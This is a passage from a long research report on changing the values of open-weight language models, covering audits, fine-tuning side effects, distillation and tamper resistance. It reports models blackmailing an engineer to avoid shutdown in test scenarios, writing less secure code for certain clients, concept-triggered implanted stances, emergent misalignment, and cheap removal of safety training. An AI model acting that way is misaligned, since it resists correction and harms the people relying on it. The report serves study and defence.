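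Min and colleagues audited five families of models with 360 prompts each and found recurring differences on nine of 12 sensitive topics. An unusual answer isn't necessarily wrong, and the audit would miss a slant that all the models share. It would help a buyer see where an altered model differs from other models before deciding whether those differences matter.

The same study used LoRA and a small set of biased texts to give a model a stance on one concept. The concept itself triggered the stance, without a rare trigger word. A buyer who tested the model only on other subjects would have had no reason to suspect anything.

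### Code written for the American government

Question-and-answer tests can also miss effects that appear only when a model does practical work. Qwen3-Coder's 130 per cent rise in vulnerabilities for a US government client, mentioned earlier, is one example. For *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American one on programming tasks such as building an internal console for administrators. Of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5, one had an increase of 20 per cent and the other 5 per cent (the published chart makes it hard to tell which). Kimi K2.5's score didn't change, and the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an 18 per cent fall. Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score of the five, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports, so insecure code is not a general feature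 of Chinese models.

A political questionnaire would not detect this, because the output is a working program with no political content. Booz Allen reports that the flaws passed standard code review and that only security testing revealed them.

Each test also needs to be run more than once. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times because the same prompt could produce a refusal in one run and poor code in the next. Suppose a model writes dangerously flawed code for a certain client in one of every five runs. A single run would miss the problem 80 per cent of the time, while 15 runs would miss it only 3.5 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁵).

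The size and cause of the effect are uncertain. The 130 per cent figure compares code written for a federal agency with code written for no stated client, so it doesn't show whether another country's government would have received better code. Because of refusals, the team could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. The company's technical appendix is also inconsistent about refusals. According to its text, every Chinese model refused every task directed against China and accepted the matching task about Russia, but in its chart no model's average refusal rate is above 80 per cent.

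Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but it still recommends banning such models from government work and critical infrastructure. It also has a commercial interest, because it promotes its own ability to test these models.

Some support comes from a CBS News report that the security company CrowdStrike found 50 per cent more vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's code when it told the model the work was for an adversary of the Chinese government. Of the altered models described earlier, only Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder comes with a comparable test.

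Long conversations are another gap in the testing. The SafeGene tests, for instance, used only single requests with single answers. A user who argues with a model for 20 turns may get it to return to a position it avoided in its first reply.

### Training on the reasons for an answer

Research on a different problem gives some idea of how to make trained values carry over to new situations. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes misbehaved in invented scenarios when doing so would help them reach a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training data for correcting this.

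The team started with about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the test, in which the assistant always behaved well. Training on these reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then added discussion of the ethics of the situation to the assistant's answers. The behaviour in the examples was unchanged, but the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

In another dataset, which looked much less like the test, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the answers followed the written constitution that Anthropic uses for Claude. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment, where test-like scenarios had brought little improvement. The result also depended on a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit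 the constitution better. When the team left out that step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

Anthropic's released models showed the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. This should worry anyone who buys an altered model based on its developer's score. Removing duplicate prompts, as Nous did, rules out memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the change extends to subjects the training didn't cover.

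Kutasov and colleagues also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the prompt gave the assistant a name other than Claude. Some of the good behaviour seems to have depended on the model playing the character called Claude. Companies routinely give a chatbot a new name and personality, so a newspaper should test its model under the name and instructions that readers will encounter.

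All these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, but there is some outside evidence that the approach works elsewhere. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the idea on toy models, which are deliberately simple models for studying training. They found that training on the reason for a behaviour can make it generalise better than training on examples alone.

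An unreviewed model card, *Mixture-ratio sweep*, describes an adapter for Qwen3.6-27B trained partly on conversations about difficult advice. Across 78 scenarios in areas such as healthcare, finance and hiring, the adapter reduced the rate of misconduct from 37.2 to 19.2 per cent. The model's behaviour changed from bad to good in fifteen scenarios and from good to bad in one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A companion card from FriendliAI reports misconduct rates of 24.7 per cent when a tenth of the training examples were about difficult advice and 15.4 per cent when two fifths were. Like the card's other results, these lack a control for the effects of training in general.

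For value adaptation, this suggests writing examples that explain the principle behind each answer. A newsroom's examples might explain why it reports a well-documented event as fact even when a government denies it. The newsroom could then test the model on a country that isn't in the examples. If the model applies the principle there, it has learned more than a list of approved statements about China. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with contested political positions, and it could turn out differently. Most people agree that blackmail is wrong, so the reasons appear many times in pretraining data, but the reasons behind a particular school's teaching on marriage may not appear as often.

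### After the next fine-tune

New values may also disappear when somebody later trains the model for another purpose. De la Fuente and Conmy found that later fine-tuning on harmless material can erase an alignment behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. An organisation that tested only those abilities would not notice the loss.

Kutasov and colleagues had a more encouraging result. The improvements from their documents and examples lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that later training was also meant to make the model less harmful, whereas a company that trains a model to write product descriptions isn't also training it to keep its political views.

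The loss varies widely between models. In the SafeGene experiments, training on the same four harmless tasks raised the average rate of harmful answers by about half a percentage point for GLM-4-9B and by 13 points for Qwen3-1.7B. There is no comparable measurement for political answers, so an adopter can't tell in advance whether its model will lose a little or a lot.

An organisation that needs both a skill and a value profile can reduce the risk by training the skill first and the values last, or by keeping the values in a separate adapter and reapplying it after each round of training. Either way, it has to test the values after the final change to the weights.

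## What else changes when a model's values are adapted?

Adapting a model's values can also change its answers on subjects absent from the training examples. Researchers have produced such side effects by training models on insecure code, bad medical advice and ordinary mathematics problems. Few of these experiments involved political or religious values, so the typical size of the side effects from value adaptation is uncertain.

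### Why a narrow change spreads

A language model has no separate weights for each subject. An adapter, for example, adds BAx to a layer's output for every input x, where B and A are learned matrices, so it applies to questions about tax returns as well as questions about Tiananmen. Training could find matrices that leave answers about tax returns unchanged, but training only on examples about Tiananmen doesn't penalise changes to those answers.

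Let L be the model's error on the training examples, and g any other measure of its behaviour, such as the probability that it gives sound tax advice. One training step of size η changes g by about

−η ∇L · ∇g

∇L lists how L would change if each weight increased slightly, and ∇g does the same for g. The side effect is zero only if the products of their matching entries happen to sum to zero, so behaviours that depend on the same weights tend to change together.

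*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, reports an extreme case from a toy task. They taught a small Gemma model to name a colour when given a point and a word from one of seven categories, including foods, animals and emotions. The model learned the rule perfectly. They then trained it to swap the colours only when the word was about positive emotions. It learned the swap, but its accuracy in every other category fell to zero.

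A model can also be affected by what its training examples leave out. In another experiment, the same team trained a Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics, but it also became more likely to confirm wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine that it could correct when asked directly. Examples meant to teach values could have a similar gap. If every example about a government criticises it, the model might learn to criticise governments whatever the facts.

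Some side effects seem to follow associations between ideas. One member of the team had earlier fine-tuned a model on seemingly harmless examples of risky economic decisions, and the model then preferred alternative media that promote conspiracy theories. Political opinions also tend to be correlated, so training a model to favour free markets might change its answers on gun ownership too. This is a guess, but a developer could easily check it by testing the model on a few related subjects.

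### Value drift

In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use "value drift" to mean an unintended change in a model's values during training on factual material. After they fine-tuned three models on mathematics, medicine and law, the models' answers to questions about values shifted.

Their test has 60 questions and four scales: tradition against secular reasoning, security against self-expression, the group against the individual, and traditional against progressive gender roles. The model answers each question 20 times by default. OpenAI's GPT-4o compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and picks the one that is, for example, more individualistic. The model's score on a scale is the share of comparisons in which its answer is picked, and drift is how far the scores move from the original model's.

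VISA, the proposed remedy, relies on a separate model that rewrites text to fit a value profile while keeping its content. The profile is a list of ten numbers, one for each value in Schwartz's theory. To reduce drift, VISA

1. picks several value profiles and rewrites the training examples to fit each one;
2. briefly trains a copy of the model on each version;
3. scores each copy on mathematics and drift, and picks the next profiles close to the best ones.

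The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning on a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Training | Value drift | Mathematics score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.119 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | VISA | 0.078 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.077 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | VISA | 0.044 | 57.6 |

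VISA reduced drift by 35 per cent in the small model and 43 per cent in the larger one, with almost no loss in mathematics performance, but most of the drift remained. The comparison favours VISA because its search chose profiles using the same mathematics test and drift measure reported in the results. Value questions that the search had never used would be a fairer test. The results do not report variation between repeated runs, so some of the drift may be noise.

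The rewriter can also work on a model's finished answers instead of its training examples. It then needs only text, so it would work with any model. On a scale up to 1, its rewrites scored 0.87 for keeping the original content, while those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, given a simple instruction, scored 0.61. Gemini matched the target values slightly better, scoring 0.75 to the rewriter's 0.71.

But preserving a model's claims doesn't help when those claims need to change. If Qwen denies that there are forced labour camps in Xinjiang, a rewriter trained to preserve its claims would probably repeat the denial in a different tone.

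### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a much more alarming side effect, in work that *Nature* published in 2026. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. The examples didn't mention the flaws or express any harmful intention. The fine-tuned models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers were misogynistic, and others expressed a wish to destroy humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

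The rate varied widely between models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives about 20 per cent of answers for GPT-4o, about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7 per cent for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

Drake and Eberstadt studied when the effect occurs in Qwen2.5 models. After training on the same insecure code, the same 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time with LoRA and 0.3 per cent with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the rate fell from 10.4 per cent at adapter rank 1 to 1.3 per cent at rank 64.

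They suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn to write insecure code as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a general pattern of bad behaviour that the model already contains and that also makes insecure code more likely. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill separately.

This is a concern for value adaptation because LoRA costs less than full fine-tuning. But the result doesn't hold for every model, since the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters stayed at or below about 2 per cent at every rank. Full fine-tuning also isn't always safer. It led to misaligned answers 22 per cent of the time when the training data was openly bad medical advice, compared with 1 per cent when the advice was good.

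### A direction that transfers between models

To look for the general pattern in the model's activations, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the average activations during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones, and called the difference the persona direction. LoRA training on insecure code moved the activations slightly along this direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly the other way.

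They then took the direction from one model and added it to the activations of another that had only its pretraining in common with the first. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent when they added a random direction of the same size. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent, so the direction evidently contributes to the behaviour but can't be the only cause.

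Every fine-tune of the instructed model moved its activations largely back towards those of the base model, whether the code was secure or insecure and whether the method was LoRA or full fine-tuning. Models trained on secure code still gave almost no misaligned answers, so this movement alone did not cause misalignment. Value adaptation may therefore change a model's internal signals in ways that look worrying but do little harm, and finding out whether a change is harmful requires testing the model's answers.

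All of this comes from one family of models, and some of the results come from a single training run.

### Traits that pass from a teacher to a student

Many value adaptations involve training a model on another model's answers, as Nous did with Inkling's. The trained model may learn more from those answers than its developers intended.

*Subliminal Learning* (2025) reported that this can happen even when the answers have no visible connection to the trait. For instance, a teacher model with a preference for owls generated only sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them developed the same preference. The effect appeared when the teacher and student started from the same or closely matched weights.

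A short calculation helps to explain why. Suppose a student has the starting weights θ, and its teacher has the weights θ + Δ_T, where Δ_T is small and includes the trait. For any input x, let J_x be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J_xΔ_T. One training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

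Δ_S = η J_xᵀ J_x Δ_T

Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J_xΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, whatever x is about, so the student's weights never move away from the teacher's and usually move a little closer, even if x is a list of numbers. If the two models started from different weights, J_x would differ between them and this would no longer be guaranteed.

The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't predict how much of a trait the student will pick up. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that earlier work showed the effect exists but didn't systematically measure its size.

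In the July 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, CTGT tested whether the censorship in DeepSeek V4 Flash would pass to an American model in this way. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the test on Hacker News, as cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The students were versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and were trained on finance problems that contained nothing politically sensitive about China.

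CTGT then asked 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. The pairing separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss grim subjects. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, closely matching 96 human scores. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese questions differed by 45 points. On this measure, every student stayed within one point of the model it started from.

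*Subliminal Learning* would predict this result, because DeepSeek and GPT-OSS start from different weights. The test therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a Chinese model teaches another model from its own family. CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student. Semafor also notes that the test covers only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

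A preliminary forum post by Conmy (2026), *open distillation of hereditary traits 1*, reports the opposite result, also with models from different families. The teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts in a set of 90 questions about subjects that China censors. Conmy trained an adapter for one of Meta's base models, Llama-3.2-3B, on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the four that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China. Llama denied about 1 per cent of the facts before training and about 35 per cent afterwards.

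| | *Subliminal Learning* | CTGT | Conmy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights? | Yes, or closely matched | No | No |
| Student before training | Matched to the teacher | Already post-trained | Base model |
| Training material | Number sequences | 220 finance prompts | About 20,000 general prompts |
| Trait | For example, liking owls | Censorship about China | False denials about China |
| Did it transfer? | Yes | No | Largely |

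Several differences could explain why CTGT and Conmy got opposite results. Conmy used about 90 times as many prompts, and they covered almost every subject. His student was also a base model with no post-training, so it may have adopted Qwen's whole way of answering, whereas GPT-OSS already had a settled way of discussing China. Conmy doesn't know the cause. Early follow-up work suggests that political material unrelated to China may have carried the trait, in which case the transfer was not strictly subliminal.

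Other traits changed unpredictably. In a test scenario, Gemma 4 31B resorted to blackmail almost every time. Training an Nvidia model on Gemma's answers to general prompts raised its blackmail rate from about 5 to 26 per cent, but the same training left a Qwen base model at 0 to 1 per cent. These results make Nous's caution about using Nemotron as a teacher look more reasonable. Arete may also have picked up traits from Inkling besides its politics, and Nous's political test wouldn't detect them.

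### Adapters from strangers

A stranger's diff vector or adapter can carry unwanted traits even without subliminal learning, because adding it copies every change from training. The publisher may have left a trait out of the description or never noticed it. For example, someone who trained an adapter on Qwen's answers to cooking questions would have little reason to test it on questions about Xinjiang.

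Testing the source model may not be enough either. Drake and Eberstadt found that moving a direction to another model could reveal behaviour that the source model represented internally but didn't express. They moved activations rather than weight changes, so nobody knows how often this happens with a diff vector. But a publisher could in principle test an adapter honestly, find nothing wrong and still pass on a problem that appears only in the new model.

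Reading the training examples, if the publisher has released them, is one way to look for hidden traits. This works for obvious faults. Azarbal and colleagues say a researcher could have spotted the bias in both of their training sets by hand. Reading the examples would not have worked for Conmy's data, where removing every example that looked relevant left the false denials in place.

Testers can check a model's answers without seeing the training examples, but they need many repeats to detect rare behaviour, as with models fine-tuned on insecure code. If 3.4 per cent of a model's answers are misaligned, a test of 20 answers has a 50 per cent chance of finding none.

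The recipient of an adapter can also ask the model thousands of ordinary questions with and without the adapter, then read the answers that changed most. An adapter described as a cooking assistant should hardly affect answers about history. This comparison would miss a deliberately hidden trigger if none of the questions contained it.

Measurements inside the model may eventually help. Drake and Eberstadt compared how strongly different weight changes aligned with the persona direction. The change from LoRA training on insecure code aligned 3.7 times as strongly as a random change of the same size, while the change from LoRA training on secure code aligned 1.7 times as strongly. This method requires no generated answers, but it does require an existing misbehaving model from which to extract the direction.

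Drake and Eberstadt also devised a probe of the training data that correctly ranked four datasets by how much misalignment they caused. A random ranking would be right one time in 24, so the result is promising but weak evidence. Neither method has a measured detection rate for adapters found outside experiments.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

The obvious precaution is to mix examples of good general behaviour into the training set. Azarbal and colleagues compared this with six other methods. They trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice, a deliberately difficult test of whether they could confine a change to one subject. Each method could use about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

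Simply mixing in these examples did not help, and general behaviour got slightly worse. Giving them more weight in training helped, but the model then learned the intended task less well. A KL penalty, like the one used in reinforcement learning, made better use of the same examples. The team applied it only to the general examples, which left the model free to change its medical answers. The penalty and direct preference optimisation gave the best combinations of task performance and general behaviour, but both still involved a trade-off. A larger penalty preserves more of the original behaviour but also reduces the intended change.

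The choice of examples matters as much as the method. In the experiment on agreeing with users, corrections about capital cities did not stop the model from confirming wrong greatest common divisors; only examples about greatest common divisors did. A developer changing a model's answers on China should therefore include protected examples about neighbouring subjects, such as other countries' politics, as well as general chat. The protected examples must leave out any subject on which the original model is slanted, because the penalty would preserve the slant. Snowdon's developers limited how much their edit changed the model's other predictions, and the model still refused nearly all the unsafe requests it had refused before.

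Adding good answers can work better than deleting bad ones. When Conmy added 660 prompts about China with answers from Gemma, the share of facts that Llama denied fell to about 5 per cent; with Qwen's answers, it rose to 48 per cent. In the blackmail experiment, deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play made no difference, but replacing their answers with another model's lowered the blackmail rate from 26 to 9 per cent. Such repairs are cheap, but the developer has to know which trait to repair.

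The same is true of inoculation, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to that instruction rather than as a general habit, and the developer leaves the instruction out after training. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code test, inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 per cent to zero.

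Interfering with the persona direction has less predictable effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* cites a result from Drake and Eberstadt in which removing the direction throughout LoRA training cut misaligned answers from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent. Removing a random direction left them at 4.4 per cent. But pushing a model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice roughly doubled its misaligned answers, from 24 to about 50 per cent.

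Nearly all these methods work during training, so they can't help someone who has downloaded a finished adapter. Safe LoRA, one of the seven that Azarbal and colleagues tested, is an exception. It compares a base model with its aligned version to find the weight changes associated with safe behaviour, then keeps only the part of the adapter that fits them. It did worse than the other leading methods in the medical test and poorly in the test on agreeing with users, possibly because the difference between the two models captures refusals better than honesty.

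## What control does a developer keep after releasing the weights?

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up nearly all control over the copies. It can't change them, take them back, or see what people do with them. Its only remaining influence comes from its earlier decisions about the model's default values and knowledge, and about whether to release the model at all.

The table compares this with a closed model whose developer sells a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads training examples, the developer trains the model on them, and the customer uses the tuned model online without receiving the weights.

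| Means of control | Open weights | Closed model with a fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | Lasts until someone changes it | Customers can change it only as far as the developer allows |
| Licence terms | Still apply, but breaches are hard to find | Developer can close the customer's account |
| Usage monitoring | None on other people's machines | Covers requests and training examples |
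| Withdrawal | Stops new official downloads only | Stops all use |
| Updates | Users decide whether to install them | Developer can impose them |
| Choice of what to release | Final once the weights are out | Developer can change its mind |

### What happens to the copies

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate how releasing the weights reduces a developer's control. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Whoever runs an open-weight model can also switch off the filters that its developer put around it to catch harmful requests.

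A licence still applies to a downloaded model, but the developer has to discover a breach before it can act on one. Casper and colleagues describe how a developer can build a watermark (a hidden identifying pattern) into the weights, or use statistical tests to check whether one model descends from another. Neither method helps much when someone runs a model privately, because the developer has no weights or answers to examine.

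New versions reach users slowly because many people keep building on old models. Portable fine-tuning could help developers speed up adoption, since users who can transfer their own changes to a new version have less reason to stay on a flawed one.

A developer has more chances to intervene if it offers fine-tuning as a service than if it releases the weights, because it can screen the customer's examples, alter the training procedure and repair the finished model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that a developer can't enforce defences during or after fine-tuning once other people have the weights. Screening can fail because customers may disguise harmful examples, and Casper and colleagues list detecting them as an open problem. But a developer running the service can still watch what the fine-tuned model does and shut it down. The developer can also reject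 a value profile it dislikes, which is a drawback for a newspaper or school that disagrees with the developer.

Some developers may prefer to release a model in stages, first to a few testers, then through a fine-tuning service and finally as weights. At each stage they can learn how people use the model and still change their plans. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping part of the model on the developer's server, which slows the model down, and encrypting the weights, which so far works only for models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

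### Training the weights to resist modification

Researchers have been able to undo the safety training of open models cheaply since 2023. One defence, tamper resistance, is to train the weights so that later fine-tuning can't easily remove the model's refusals. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. Others disrupt the activations that harmful text produces inside the model.

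Researchers who propose these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the most that other researchers have confirmed is only several hundred training steps. Nous Research trained Arete-27B for 1,202 steps, so a defence of that strength would probably have failed, even if Alibaba had designed one to protect Qwen's political answers.

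In the most systematic test of 2026, Hossain and colleagues modified 21 models in nine ways, searching each time for the most damaging settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full and specific help), and counted only modified models that kept at least 90 per cent of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models, including five with published defences, reached at least 0.74.

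The best of those five defences, TAR, lowered the worst score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. It also severely damaged the model, which scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before anyone modified it, compared with about 45 per cent for the original. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

The team then applied seven defences to three models of about 8 billion parameters, and none withstood full-strength modification. The strongest result came from a much weaker test, which allowed at most 64 training steps on mostly harmless data. A defence called Booster, tuned for that test, lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the score was still at least 0.82. Preliminary tests on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters suggest that larger models are no harder to modify.

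Few developers seem to test whether a model can be retrained for harmful purposes before they release its weights. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying this before release.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

The other defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this with knowledge that could be relevant to biological weapons, using harmless exam questions about related biology as a stand-in for the dangerous material.

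For the paper Deep Ignorance, researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. A list of technical terms flagged about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

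On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and the team saw no loss of unrelated knowledge. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. That is eight times as many steps and nearly three times as many tokens as in Arete's training, and more than ten times what earlier defences withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid the defence the team used for comparison.

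O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. When the team gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they answered well. Adding a defence that disrupts activations prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. The team also tested only small models without instruction training, and used only multiple-choice questions.

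The 2026 evidence on filtering is thinner than the evidence on tamper resistance. Hossain and colleagues left filtering out of their experiments. Casper and colleagues report mixed results, including a test in which filtering didn't work for gpt-oss. They say comparison is difficult because developers often don't disclose how much they removed. Casper is also an author of both *Deep Ignorance* and *TamperBench*, so these three assessments aren't fully independent.

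### Locking knowledge while leaving values open

A defence that made all of a model's behaviour permanent would also prevent legitimate changes. If Alibaba had been able to make Qwen's answers permanent, nobody could have made Arete or Snowdon from it.

Companies also retrain models for reasons that hardly anyone would object to. Inflection AI, which makes a personal chatbot called Pi, fine-tuned one of Nvidia's Nemotron models to make it less sycophantic and less likely to encourage unhealthy attachment. Alice, the company that supplied the data, claimed in a press release in Business News This Week that the alignment score was 30 per cent better, with only 1.6 per cent unnecessary refusals. A general lock on the model's behaviour would have blocked this retraining whether or not it worked.

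A developer could try to protect only refusals about weapons and crime, but this may be hard to do precisely because different kinds of refusal are connected. The cruder version of Snowdon's edit, for example, weakened refusals of unsafe requests along with political evasions. Protecting one kind of refusal might similarly preserve others.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would ease this conflict. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that never saw them lacks that knowledge. A propensity, such as being toxic or following a particular set of principles, doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model can learn it from many kinds of text. By filtering the training data, a developer might therefore lastingly limit what a model knows about weapons while leaving whoever runs it free to change its values.

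The evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it directly. A separate study with models of up to 500 million parameters also found that filtering out knowledge has a lasting effect. By contrast, two teams that filtered out toxic or harmful text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues retested models from one of these teams and found no consistent improvement in resistance to fine-tuning. These studies used different models, filters and tests, so something other than the distinction between knowledge and values could explain the results.

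A better experiment would filter dangerous knowledge out of one model, fine-tune copies of it to several value profiles, and check whether the values changed while the knowledge stayed out. The fine-tuning on unrelated text tests part of this, but it was not meant to change the model's values.

Some subjects are also hard to divide into safe and harmful knowledge. Someone who knows how to find a flaw in a program knows much of what an attacker needs, and Casper and colleagues list cybersecurity among the areas where it is unclear whether filtering can separate good uses from bad. Political disputes often depend on facts, too. A model that had never read about the killings in Beijing in 1989 couldn't describe them, whatever values somebody trained into it.

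### The censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that methods for aligning models work as well for censorship as for safety. A developer can use the same technique to train a model to refuse questions about bombs or questions about a massacre, and whoever chooses the values decides which. They count a use as clear misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

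The main example is China, whose internet regulator reportedly requires developers to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The argument also applies to companies. Elon Musk's company changed its Grok model's instructions so that its answers would reflect his political views, and some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler.

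According to Ball and Hackemann, filtering pretraining data takes the most money and skill but changes a model most deeply. Post-training is cheaper, but other people can train its effects away. Hidden instructions and output filters are the easiest to apply and the most superficial. Filtering pretraining data lasted best as a defence in the experiments above, so it would also be the most durable way to censor a model. Chinese engineers already filter politically "problematic" material out of training data.

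A training-data filter on history might still be easier to undo than one on biology. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole scientific fields lasts better than filtering out narrow topics, and a newspaper could teach a model about one event by fine-tuning it on a modest number of articles or including them in the prompt.

Ball and Hackemann consider the reply that censors don't need alignment methods, because a government can ban a model outright. That is true, but people know when they can't reach a banned model, whereas they may not notice a slanted answer. To the reply that laws and courts prevent such abuse in liberal democracies, they answer that this depends on states being able to check models, including foreign ones, and that American free-speech law might even protect a company that slants its own model.

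Despite their warning, Ball and Hackemann think alignment research should continue, because poorly aligned models have reportedly contributed to suicides and because criminals would find unrestricted models more useful. They reject the argument a libertarian could make, that the research should stop because adults can decide for themselves what to read. They prefer independent audits, competition between many models and better public education.

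The same libertarian might see ways around a model's restrictions as insurance against censorship, much like virtual private networks on the internet. Open weights provide stronger insurance because someone can retrain the model and share the result. A government that imposes political refusals would have an obvious reason to demand tamper resistance for every behaviour, which would remove that insurance.

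### Why defaults may still matter

Ball and Hackemann focus on the original developers because they think people who fine-tune models have few resources and limited reach. The point about resources is weaker now that an ordinary organisation can afford to adapt a model's values.

How many people use a model's derivatives is harder to judge. Counting the derivatives doesn't measure this, because a derivative may have no users. Casper and colleagues explain that better figures are difficult to collect because people run open models on their own machines, and nobody can observe all those machines from one place.

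Some derivatives keep the original model's slant, as Perplexity's decision models and some of the Japanese adaptations did. Counting derivatives therefore overestimates how many people have moved away from the developer's defaults.

Users can get a model with different values without retraining it themselves. If Airbnb adapted the Qwen model it uses for customer service, every customer who talked to it would get answers from the adapted model. A few large adopters could matter more than thousands of hobbyists, so the share of conversations that take place with an adapted model would be more informative than the share of users who retrain one.

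How much a developer can rely on defaults depends on the harm. Political slant has its effect by reaching many people who never chose it, so the default still matters even if a minority switch to an altered model. An attack on a computer network takes only one capable person, and the default will not deter them.

### Release decisions in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several Chinese developers began to limit what they released. In October, Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to attack computer systems, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*.

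Tencent followed with Hy4 on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company trained the model to find and fix software flaws but excluded material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent planned to publish the weights later, along with a report on its safety tests.

On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. According to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, the company had removed training data meant to improve attacks and went further by keeping the weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* reports that Alibaba promised to release smaller Qwen4 models openly.

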